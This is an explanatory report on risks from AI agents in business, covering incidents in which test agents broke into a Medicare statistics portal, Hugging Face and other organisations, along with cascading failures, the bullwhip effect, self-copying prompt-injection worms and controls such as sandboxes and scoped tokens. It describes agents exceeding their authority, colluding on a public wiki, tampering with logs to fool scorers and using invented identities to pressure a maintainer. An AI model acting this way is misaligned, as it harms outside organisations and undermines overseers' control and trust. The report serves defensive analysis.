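In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that disables security updates to maximise uptime, the share of time a system is running. Suppose a server has to go offline for 30 minutes a month to install updates. Its uptime can't exceed 99.93 percent in a 30-day month, but without the updates it could reach 100 percent. A human administrator would take it for granted that the server also has to stay secure, but whether an agent does depends on how its developer trained it.

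The deployer could add a rule against disabling updates, but the agent might then postpone them every month, which the rule doesn't forbid. An agent can combine its tools in more ways than anyone can list, so some limits will always go unstated.

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a program scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model can raise its score without doing what the developers wanted, training encourages that too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this reward hacking and illustrates it with a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. A program learnt to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

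A deployer can rewrite a badly worded goal, but it can't see or edit the habits that a model acquired in training.

### A research task that ended in a break-in

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking up spending on medicine for an internal test visited a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. At first it retrieved aggregate figures, as researchers do, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent hacked into the portal after the portal blocked its access to some information.

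Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the notification that OpenAI later sent. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. A briefing for the responsible minister called the incident "low impact".

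OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency took the portal offline five days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

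By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Like other incident counts, that total doesn't give a failure rate.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real organisations

The other incidents began with agents that had instructions to hack something. Developers test models' hacking skills by having an agent break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. In July, OpenAI was running a set of 898 such tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it hadn't applied all the safeguards it uses for its public products.

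The agents found ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. It then isolated the main model responsible, which it had never intended to release, and delayed its largest training runs.

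METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the motive. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They had already worked out what their flags should be, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject any flag not captured by the intended method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer didn't check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

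The agents' written reasoning, the text a model produces while it works through a task, shows that they identified the attack as outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway, although a few declined. This partly revises an early view of the incident. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents may not have regarded their work as cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's findings support Carreira on the motive. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents they describe as often unreliable to read most of the transcripts, so their counts are approximate.

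OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

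In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In a fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to reach more of that company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's web application but stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

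Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor estimate of how readily the models attack real systems, because in most runs the agent may never have come across a real system it could mistake for its target.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of these runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

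| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted this way in 21 percent of its runs, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on public websites, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run malicious code.

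AISI detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and stopped the runs within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented harm. The NCSC later warned that detecting such incidents after they happen would not be enough.

### What these incidents show about ordinary work

In all four cases, the models ran without some or all of the safeguards on public products. The agents at Hugging Face, in Anthropic's tests and at AISI also had orders to attack a computer system. Those three incidents show that current models can break into real companies, and that an agent with orders to attack one system may attack others. They are weak evidence of how an agent would behave when given an ordinary business task, such as buying bearings.

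When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tasks with safeguards, namely the standing instructions and surrounding program used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A company with many agents could still see violations after such a reduction. If agents went out of bounds in 10 percent of difficult tasks without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would leave 10 cases in every 10,000 such tasks.

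Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. These include classifiers that look for misuse such as hacking. They might not help with a purchasing agent that exceeds its instructions, because two payments of $4,600 to an approved supplier don't resemble a cyberattack.

The Medicare breach resembles office work more closely. The agent's task was to find some figures, and it met an ordinary refusal, as workplace agents often will when a login has expired or a supplier's website hides its prices. However, it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, so the breach doesn't show that a commercial product would have done the same.

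The PocketOS deletion involved a commercially available product. The coding agent apparently misjudged what it was deleting, but it also took an unauthorised step by using a token it had found, which nobody had told it to do. The case involved none of the deception that AISI saw, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

Pistillo and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which models sabotaged the organisations they served, blackmailed them or leaked their information, but caution that models will not necessarily do this once deployed.

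### Whose insider the agent was

An insider has authorised access to an organisation, so the same agent can be an insider at one organisation and an outsider at another.

| Incident | Assigned task | Developer | Deployer | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Find spending figures | OpenAI | OpenAI | Services Australia |
| Hugging Face | Hack practice systems | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
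| Anthropic's tests | Hack practice systems | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Irregular | Three organisations |
| AISI's tests | Hack practice systems | Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | An open-source project and its maintainer |

The organisations in the last column had given the agents no more access than the public has, so to them the agents were outside attackers. Hugging Face is a partial exception, because the agents used login credentials that some of its users had accidentally exposed online. To Hugging Face, that part of the attack looked like the work of a compromised insider.

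The agents were insiders at the organisations that deployed them, because those organisations ran them on their own computers and gave them access. OpenAI was harmed directly when its agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal service that supplied software packages on 4 July, and again when the agents took over one of its research clusters. The Hugging Face incident was therefore an insider incident at OpenAI as well as an outside attack on Hugging Face. The harm to AISI was less direct. No agent attacked its own systems, but it had to stop its tests, warn the people its agents had contacted, and clean up what they had left on GitHub.

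The AISI case was the only one in which different organisations developed and deployed the models. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained them, while AISI chose the task, opened the internet connection and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Most companies will be in AISI's position, renting a model whose training they can't inspect and deciding what it can reach. If a company's agent breaks into a supplier's system, the attack comes from that company's computers and accounts, regardless of who trained the model. It is less clear who would be legally responsible. Australia's government is still considering whether the Medicare breach broke the law, even though OpenAI built and ran the agent.

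An agent can be an insider at two companies at once. For example, a company's purchasing agent might use its customer login for a supplier's ordering system to read the prices that other customers pay. By CISA's definition, the agent is an insider at the supplier too, because it has authorised access there. The supplier never chose the agent, however, and may not know that a program is using the login.

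Agents can also cause trouble using access that is open to everyone. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, as a message board for about two months. They made more than 15,000 edits, in which they shared tips on cheating and hiding their behaviour, according to the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers. Anyone may edit the wiki, so this wasn't a break-in, but its moderators still had to delete the pages.

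### Misaligned goals, poor instructions or faulty tests

Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a mismatch between a model's behaviour and what its developer or deployer intended). By contrast, OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face attack was as much an alignment failure as a security failure, according to CyberScoop.

Faulty tests played a part. The models in Anthropic's tests had false information about where they were, and OpenAI says a misconfigured test at Irregular also gave its models internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack, which suggests that being stuck drove much of the activity. At AISI, errors in some runs led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the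 task within the rules.

But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed. Anthropic attributed Mythos 5's earlier behaviour to the model being misinformed about its internet connection. That explanation doesn't fit AISI's test well, because AISI opened the connection on purpose. It may still explain part of the behaviour, since AISI can't yet tell how far the agent treated the exercise as fictional. Even when a broken test leaves an agent stuck, that doesn't explain why it attacks a stranger instead of stopping to report the problem.

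Poor instructions may explain some of that. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where a model could look for the flag, and AISI's didn't forbid deceiving people. OpenAI measured a large improvement under ChatGPT's conditions, which is consistent with this explanation, but the company changed the instructions and the surrounding program together, so nobody can tell how much the wording contributed.

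Agents often identified the missing limit themselves, which is the strongest evidence against blaming the instructions. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but kept going. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that the internet was simulated. One agent in the Hugging Face attack called it "arguably unauthorized" before carrying on. A model's written reasoning isn't a complete record of what caused its actions, but these agents wrote down the objection before they acted, so the limit was at least in the text they were working from.

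Whether the agents had misaligned goals depends on how the term is defined. Anthropic saw no sign that a model in its runs was pursuing a goal of its own. METR found that when agents tampered with records of their actions, their stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people. In this sense, the agents were still trying to complete their tasks, much like an employee who falsifies a report to meet a target.

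Some agents at Hugging Face volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help other agents cheat. Another paused over whether to run unauthorised code, then ran it after a second agent posted "GO". Neither OpenAI nor the scorer had given them any reason to put the group first. OpenAI believes the habit of communicating carried over from training in which agents were supposed to work together. It also reports that attempts to find hidden files and test tools' limits became more common during a training run behind the main model, and that the training reinforced them. METR's investigation didn't cover training, so this part of the explanation rests on OpenAI's own account.

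The evidence supports a combination of these explanations. Faulty tests and missing limits created the opportunity, and some models tended to continue when they should have stopped. The strength of that tendency matters most to a deployer, because agents at work will also encounter broken systems and incomplete instructions. Anthropic points out that only the newest of its three models stopped, but the three faced different situations, and the newest had already broken into a company before it stopped.

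A controlled test would give the same model a solvable task and an impossible one, each with and without an explicit limit, and count how often it exceeded its authority. The manufacturer could run a small version with dummy accounts by giving its purchasing agent a $9,200 invoice while the manager is away and checking whether the agent waits for approval or splits the invoice into two payments of $4,600.

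## How one agent's failure spreads through linked workflows and supply chains

Suppose a supplier writes that its factory will close for two weeks, and the manufacturer's purchasing agent records a closure of two months. A planning agent reads that record and cuts next month's production. A sales agent reads the new plan and warns a customer that its machines will be late. The customer's purchasing agent then orders from one of the manufacturer's competitors. Every agent after the first acted sensibly on what it read.

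A cascade is a failure that spreads because other agents, systems or firms act on a faulty output. The loss may fall on a company that did not know the agent existed.

### Cascades and shared flaws

Many agents can fail at the same time without a cascade. If 100 purchasing agents misread invoices after the same model update, they share a flaw, but none has passed it to another. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, lists cascading failures separately from "monoculture collapse", its term for failures that come from agents being too alike. Snyk's *Cascading Failures* similarly uses the term only for the spread of a fault, and classifies the original fault under another heading, such as poisoned memory.

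The repair depends on whether one agent made an error or many agents share a fault. Switching off the agent that misread the closure date would limit the damage if someone did it quickly, but switching off one of the 100 agents with the faulty update would leave the other 99 misreading invoices. Reversing the update would fix all 100, but it wouldn't restore a production plan that another agent had already changed because of a misread invoice.

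A shared flaw can also help a failure spread, because an agent is less likely to detect a wrong date that comes from another copy of the same model.

Testing agents individually won't reveal how they behave together. The Gradient Institute writes in its report that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents", and that this holds even when a single organisation controls them all. Microsoft reached a similar view after experiments with a simulated marketplace, where agents shared information rapidly and failures spread just as fast.

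### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out an influential theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about nuclear plants, chemical works and other hazardous systems. He argued that a system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will have serious accidents sooner or later, however careful its staff are. A system has interactive complexity when faults in separate parts can combine in ways that its designers didn't foresee and its operators can't easily see. It has tight coupling when each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack in which to notice and correct a problem.

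The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical failure that fits this theory closely. Planning, retrieval and execution agents delegate to one another with little checking. A small coordination flaw makes them repeatedly replan and hand over vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then fail partway through their tasks and invent results, which other agents accept as true. With the system weakened, one agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which returns harmful instructions that compromise a second agent. False information spreads until the agents expose sensitive data.

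An engineer who found the coordination flaw in testing would probably have expected it to make the system slow and run up a large bill. The flaw alone gave no hint of a data leak, which required the overload, the invented results and the bad tool together. This hard-to-foresee interaction between faults is an example of interactive complexity. The system is also tightly coupled, because each agent uses another's output as soon as it arrives.

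A deployer can often loosen the coupling without simplifying the system. The manufacturer aims to keep three weeks' supply of bearings, so staff have days to notice a missed order before production stops. Its payments have no such slack, since the agent can release 20 an hour. Holding payments overnight would give staff time to catch a mistake, but it would annoy some suppliers.

### A simple model of spread

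Whether a fault dies out or keeps spreading depends mainly on how many other agents each faulty output reaches (k) and the probability that each of them accepts it (a). If every agent that accepts the fault produces a faulty output of its own, each affected agent affects R = ka others on average.

The first agent affects R others, those affect R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected number of affected agents, counting the first, is 1 + R + R² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − R). With k = 3, the results are:

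| Chance of acceptance, a | R | Expected number affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | No such limit |

When R is near 1, small changes in acceptance (a) have a large effect on how many agents the fault reaches. Lowering a from 0.3 to 0.2 cuts the expected number by three-quarters. If a is 0.4, each round affects on average 20 percent more agents than the one before, and the fault would reach about 32 agents after ten rounds.

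These are averages, and individual cases vary widely. If the three recipients decide independently, a fault with a = 0.3 gets no further than the first agent about 34 percent of the time (0.7³). Even at a = 0.4, about 56 percent of faults eventually stop spreading by chance. A company could therefore see several harmless mistakes in a row and wrongly conclude that its agents don't pass them on.

An engineer can estimate k by listing which agents read a given agent's output, and can reduce it by separating agents that don't need to communicate. In the agencies' example of a compromised customer support agent, the attacker moves on to the billing and refund agents because the company hasn't separated them.

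The acceptance rate, a, is much harder to estimate. Salesforce offers a rough guide from tests in which researchers planted false content for agents to find by web search. In controlled tests, about 80 percent of queries returned the planted answer. When agents could also search more than 100,000 genuine documents, nearly one query in four did. For k = 3, an acceptance rate of one in four gives R = 0.75 and four affected agents, while 80 percent gives R = 2.4. But an agent might trust a colleague's message more or less than a web page, and Salesforce sells a product meant to protect agents from such content.

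The model leaves out a good deal. It sets no limit on the number of faulty agents, though a company with 40 agents can't have 100 faulty ones. Two agents may pass the same error to a third, in which case the second transmission adds no new faulty agent. An error may also return to the agent that made it and look like independent confirmation. People sometimes notice errors and intervene, and agents that run on the same AI model don't decide independently. The model of spread also doesn't include time, so it can't distinguish ten agents failing in a minute from ten failing in a month. It counts a misspelt address and a misdirected $4,600 payment as one fault each, and ignores that an error's severity can change as it spreads.

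### How a small change grows along a supply chain

In a supply chain, the error itself can grow. Suppose customers buy 100 units of a product each week from a retailer, which orders from a wholesaler, which orders from a distributor, which orders from a factory. Each firm orders the amount it was just asked for, plus twice any increase, in case demand keeps rising. One week, customers buy 110 units.

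| Firm | Units requested of it | Increase on 100 | Units it orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 110 | 10 | 130 |
| Wholesaler | 130 | 30 | 190 |
| Distributor | 190 | 90 | 370 |

A 10 percent rise in sales has become a 270 percent rise in orders to the factory. If sales stay at 110 the following week and the firms react to decreases in the same way, the retailer orders 110, the wholesaler 70 and the distributor nothing. Orders to the factory fall from 370 units to zero, although customers are still buying 10 percent more than they did before the rise.

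This is the bullwhip effect, the tendency of orders to vary more the further they are from the final customer. Researchers usually measure it as the variability of demand at one level divided by the variability at the level below. *AIM-Bench* (2025) uses this measure in its tests of language models as inventory managers. In the example, each firm triples the change it sees.

Each firm in the example followed a cautious rule, using the only information it had, and none made an error. If customers had still bought 100 units but the retailer's agent had misread the figure as 110, the factory would have received the same order for 370.

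Besides reading too much into a rise in demand, firms amplify orders by buying in large batches, buying ahead when prices change, and asking for too much when suppliers ration scarce goods, according to earlier research. Agents that read email could react to rationing unusually fast. If a supplier told all its customers about a two-week closure, each customer's agent might order early within minutes, and the supplier would see a surge in demand that reflected no real need.

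### Agents in the Beer Game

The standard experiment on this effect is the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides every week how much beer to order from the next level up. Shipments typically take two weeks, the players can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Both unsold stock and unfilled orders cost money.

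In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with AI agents and compared the results with those of more than 100 students from 12 classes at Georgia Tech who had played under the same conditions. The choice of model affected the results most. Without shared information, many older models had roughly ten times the student teams' costs. Microsoft's Phi-4 and a DeepSeek model broke basic ordering rules in more than 25 percent of cases. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut total costs by 70 percent.

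The best of many set-ups used a small model, Qwen-3 4B, with improved instructions, shared data and limits on orders. Over 30 games, its average cost was up to 80 percent below that of the students. A company that connected an ordinary model to its ordering system shouldn't expect similar savings. Earlier research found that experienced managers play the game about as well as students, so the students are a reasonable comparison.

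Agents with low average costs could still be unreliable. For many of the older models, total costs varied by 13 to 46 percent of the mean across identical games. When Long and colleagues kept customer demand the same in every game, the retailer's orders stayed fairly steady, but orders varied more at each level above it and were most erratic at the factory. The differences also grew from week to week, because an unusual order early in the game changes the stock and backlog that later decisions depend on. Long and colleagues call this the "agent bullwhip". Unlike the ordinary bullwhip effect, which needs a change in demand to amplify, it can start from randomness in an agent's own decisions.

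Sampling several answers to each decision and combining them didn't solve the problem, which suggests that the models had a poor ordering policy as well as random noise. Two other measures worked better. Extra training that rewarded agents for the performance of the whole chain gave the largest improvement, but it requires data from every level, which separate companies may not want to share. Giving each agent a fixed budget was simpler, and it meant that an agent that ran out of stock didn't have the money to place an enormous order. The manufacturer's purchasing agent has a limit of $5,000 on each payment, but that limit doesn't stop it from placing too many orders.

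Sharing information helped people too in a 2006 experiment, where showing every player the stock levels along the chain reduced the bullwhip effect without ending it. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeats that experiment with language models, using 11 simulated groups that play for 48 weeks under each condition. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) mixes agents that reason more and less deeply, and attributes the bullwhip effect to friction between players of different kinds. If that is right, a careful agent could still face erratic orders because a careless one is below it in the chain.

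The game is a simplified supply chain with one product and one firm at each level, and nobody can call a supplier to ask whether an order for 370 units is a mistake. Some trials are also very short. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which tests different degrees of autonomy, runs the game for ten weeks and presents it as a demonstration. These experiments are good evidence that agents can amplify changes in demand, and that newer models often do so less than older ones, but they can't be used to predict how much a real company's orders would swing.

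### Measuring errors in teams of agents

Agents inside one company can also pass errors to one another. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of organising agents by testing 260 combinations of model, task and team design. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks included financial analysis, office work, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. Every design had the same tools and the same limit on total text generated.

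In the independent design, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, a coordinating agent divided up the work and checked the results. In the decentralised design, agents debated one another. The hybrid design combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents.

| Design | Average success | Error amplification in the logs | Average turns |
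|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The 17.2 amplification figure estimates how much extra work comes from failures of coordination, based on the logs of each run. It doesn't mean that independent agents get 17 times as many answers wrong. On average, the independent teams failed at 63.0 percent of tasks and the single agent at 53.4 percent, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio for whole tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3. They also found that the amplification figure didn't significantly predict success by itself once they accounted for other features of the teams.

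The larger figure can't be a ratio of failure rates. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents that each make an error independently with probability p, where one surviving error spoils the result. The team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than n times p. The teams in the main experiments had at most four agents, so they could fail at most four times as often as a single agent.

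The same reasoning shows how many errors a coordinator has to catch. If four agents each have a 5 percent chance of error, the team fails 18.5 percent of the time. If a coordinator catches three-quarters of the errors, the rate falls to 4.9 percent, about the same as for one agent. If it catches only half, the team fails almost twice as often as a single agent and costs more to run.

Judging by the logs, a coordinator seems to catch omissions better than arithmetic errors. In about 16 to 25 percent of cases, single agents left out a relevant fact they had already established. The rate was 24 percent for independent teams and 8 percent for centralised ones. Arithmetic errors fell less with a coordinator, from between 21 and 24 percent to 18 percent. Hybrid teams did worse than a single agent on arithmetic because rounding errors spread between their agents, and they had by far the most misunderstandings.

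Whether a coordinator helps depends on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could study filings and news separately, centralised teams raised the success rate from 35 to 63 percent. In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, they lowered it from 57 to 28 percent, and independent teams reached only 17 percent. The teams used much of their fixed budget on messages. Purchasing is closer to the planning tasks, because an order depends on the stock figure and a payment depends on the order, but Kim and colleagues didn't test such a chain.

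A coordinator also has the largest k in the team. An attacker who takes it over can reach every other agent directly and removes the usual check on their work.

Debate between agents is a weaker safeguard if they all start from the same mistake. Promptfoo's *Cascading Agent False Consensus* describes a study with GPT-4o in which agents passed on and re-cited a single planted falsehood until they agreed it was fact. Agents could come to accept the manufacturer's two-month closure in the same way. After the planning and sales agents have repeated it, three internal records support the wrong date and only one email contradicts it.

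### Prompts that copy themselves

The falsehood in that study spread because agents happened to reuse it. Researchers have also built prompt injections that instruct an agent to pass them on. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) tested such an attack on email assistants in a laboratory and named it Morris II, after a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. An infected email could make an assistant leak data and repeat the malicious text in its outgoing mail, where the next assistant could read it. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents chatting in pairs and showed that one doctored image could spread to nearly all of them.

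Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments, and the best current ones resist most injections, but the spreading model suggests that injections could still spread. If an injection works on only 2 percent of the agents that read it, R reaches 1 once each compromised agent sends it to 50 others, and a company mailing list can easily be longer than that. In practice the prompt would also have to get past email filters, which can block a text everywhere once somebody has reported it. A slip such as the wrong closure date is harder to filter because it looks like ordinary business information.

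There is still little research on how attacks spread between agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classified 116 papers by the part of the system they studied and how quickly the attack took effect. Only 9 of 144 classifications, or 6.3 percent, concerned slow or dormant attacks on coordination between agents, their suppliers or their governance. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact count is uncertain, but none of the benchmarks in the survey tested for such attacks.

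### The claim that one agent corrupts 87 percent of decisions

Many sources repeat the claim that a single compromised agent corrupts 87 percent of downstream decisions within four hours, but they disagree about where the figure comes from.

Stellar Cyber's *Top Agentic AI Security Threats in Late 2026* attributes the 87 percent figure to simulations by Galileo, which sells monitoring tools for agents, and dates them to December 2026, which is still in the future. Intelligibberish's *Your AI Agent Is the New Insider Threat* gives the date as December 2025 and mentions the simulation only the second time it uses the figure. CyborgNinja1's *87% Compromised in 4 Hours* credits a different vendor, Obsidian Security, and describes the experiment differently. In that version, an email plants false notes in one agent's memory, and four hours later 87 percent of that agent's decisions have changed.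 No other agent is involved, so this wouldn't be a cascade between agents.

Galileo did publish an article on cascading errors on 21 December 2025, *Why Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail and How to Prevent Cascading Errors* (Wells, 2025), but it describes no such experiment and gives no result for four hours. It reports failure rates of 41 to 86.7 percent across 1,642 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. Someone may have confused 86.7 with 87, since the first rounds to the second and Intelligibberish prints them in consecutive sentences. This is a guess, but it is more plausible than a lost experiment that three websites describe in incompatible ways.

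The 86.7 percent is the share of tasks that the worst system in the comparison failed to complete, for any reason, so it doesn't measure spread either. Wells says the runs came from systems in production, while Zartis' *The Compounding Errors Problem* says they came from open-source systems. The figure appears to come from a study summarised in *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, in which annotators examined more than 150 failed attempts and traced the failures to poor specifications, poor communication between agents, and inadequate checking of results.

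No known published experiment produced the 87 percent figure, so it shouldn't count as evidence. Even a real simulation with that result would be weak evidence without a description of how the agents were connected, because a designer could produce the same figure in a single step by linking the compromised agent directly to 87 of 100 others.

### Cascades in real businesses

Several real failures have spread from an AI agent to other firms through ordinary software and business relationships. The PocketOS deletion left car rental firms without their bookings, and the manipulated bot at Cline led to an unsafe release that other people downloaded. Neither failure required a second agent to accept the first one's output. The Salesloft thieves reached even more companies, though no agent's decision played a part. Obsidian Security notes that their access extended from Salesforce to services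 such as Slack and Microsoft Azure.

Agents influenced one another directly in the Hugging Face attack and in AISI's tests, both of which reached the real internet. But those agents had been instructed to hack, and none was managing a company's purchasing.

The amplified orders in the Beer Game and the self-copying prompts have appeared only in simulations and laboratories. Stellar Cyber describes a 2026 cascade at a manufacturer, in which a compromised agent for checking suppliers approved fake companies and other agents processed $3.2 million in fraudulent orders. But the page doesn't name the company or give a source, and it also cites research with a future date.

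There seems to be no well-documented case in which a fault passed from one agent to another through a company's purchasing, stock control or logistics. Such cases may be rare because few companies have linked their agents in this way. They would also be hard to recognise. The manufacturer in the opening example would see a cancelled customer order and have to trace it back through two companies and four agents to an email about a factory closing for two weeks.

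## Limiting what an agent can do

The manufacturer can't predict which email its purchasing agent will misread or which planted instruction it will follow, but it can limit beforehand what the agent will be able to do when that happens. A limit helps only if it still holds when the model is wrong, so something other than the model has to enforce it.

### Limits outside the model

An agent instructed never to pay more than $5,000 might still try to do so after reading a persuasive email. If the payment system rejects every request above $5,000, the payment will fail even if the agent attempts it.

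Instructions can also get lost. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the NCSC's August 2026 advice. During a long task, the program around a model may compress earlier text to make room, and an important constraint can disappear. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions but says deployers should not rely on prompts alone, or on the safeguards developers build into models.

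Swift, a critic quoted by Information Security Buzz, says developers often mistakenly trust a model's output. Swift would treat the output like text typed by an unknown user, because an agent's next step uses it as input. A framework that follows this advice checks a payment request from the model as strictly as a bank's website checks a form.

The agent also must not be able to change the limit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions. If the purchasing agent could edit the payment system's settings, it could raise the $5,000 limit.

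Engineers worked out most of these rules half a century ago for shared computers. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles. One was least privilege, which they valued because it limits the damage from accidents and errors as well as attacks. Others were to check every access, to refuse access unless someone has granted it, and to require two keys for sensitive actions, as a bank does for a safe-deposit box. They also wanted protection to be easy to use, so that people would routinely apply it correctly.

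Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program because the model chooses its steps as it works. A deployer can either grant access up front for every step the deployer expects, or grant it a little at a time as the work proceeds.

### One payment through every limit

Before the next $4,600 invoice for bearings arrives, the manufacturer moves its purchasing agent into a sandbox, a closed environment that holds the agent's instructions, its tools and the files for this purchase. The agent can no longer come across a payroll password in a shared folder, because the sandbox doesn't contain that folder.

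Turner and Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* both report that the NCSC advises deployers to always use a sandbox, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes this as advice for higher-risk deployments. The NCSC grades isolation on four levels, from an agent sharing a computer with other work to an agent having dedicated hardware. Agents may find flaws in a sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they reached the internet, so the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation.

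The agent also has its own identity instead of using a buyer's account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and having systems reject any key that isn't in the company's registry. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, adds that a company should tie each agent's identity to the person or system operating it. The log can then record that the purchasing agent made a payment on a particular planner's behalf. The manufacturer can also cut off the agent without locking out the planner.

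When the invoice arrives, a separate program compares it with the order and the delivery record. All three agree, so the program issues a token for one payment of $4,600 to that supplier, valid for five minutes. NIST warns that anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it, but a standard called DPoP can tie a token to a secret key, so a stolen copy is useless without the key. A proxy, a program between the agent and the payment system, adds the token after the model has produced the request. Because the model never receives the token, a planted instruction can't make the model reveal it.

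The separate program matters more than the five-minute lifetime. If the agent could get a new token on request, an attacker who controlled the agent could keep requesting more. Short lifetimes also help less if a thief stays inside the system that holds or issues the tokens. The Salesloft thieves used stolen tokens for at least ten days. Tokens that lasted an hour would have forced them to keep stealing new ones, which they might have managed.

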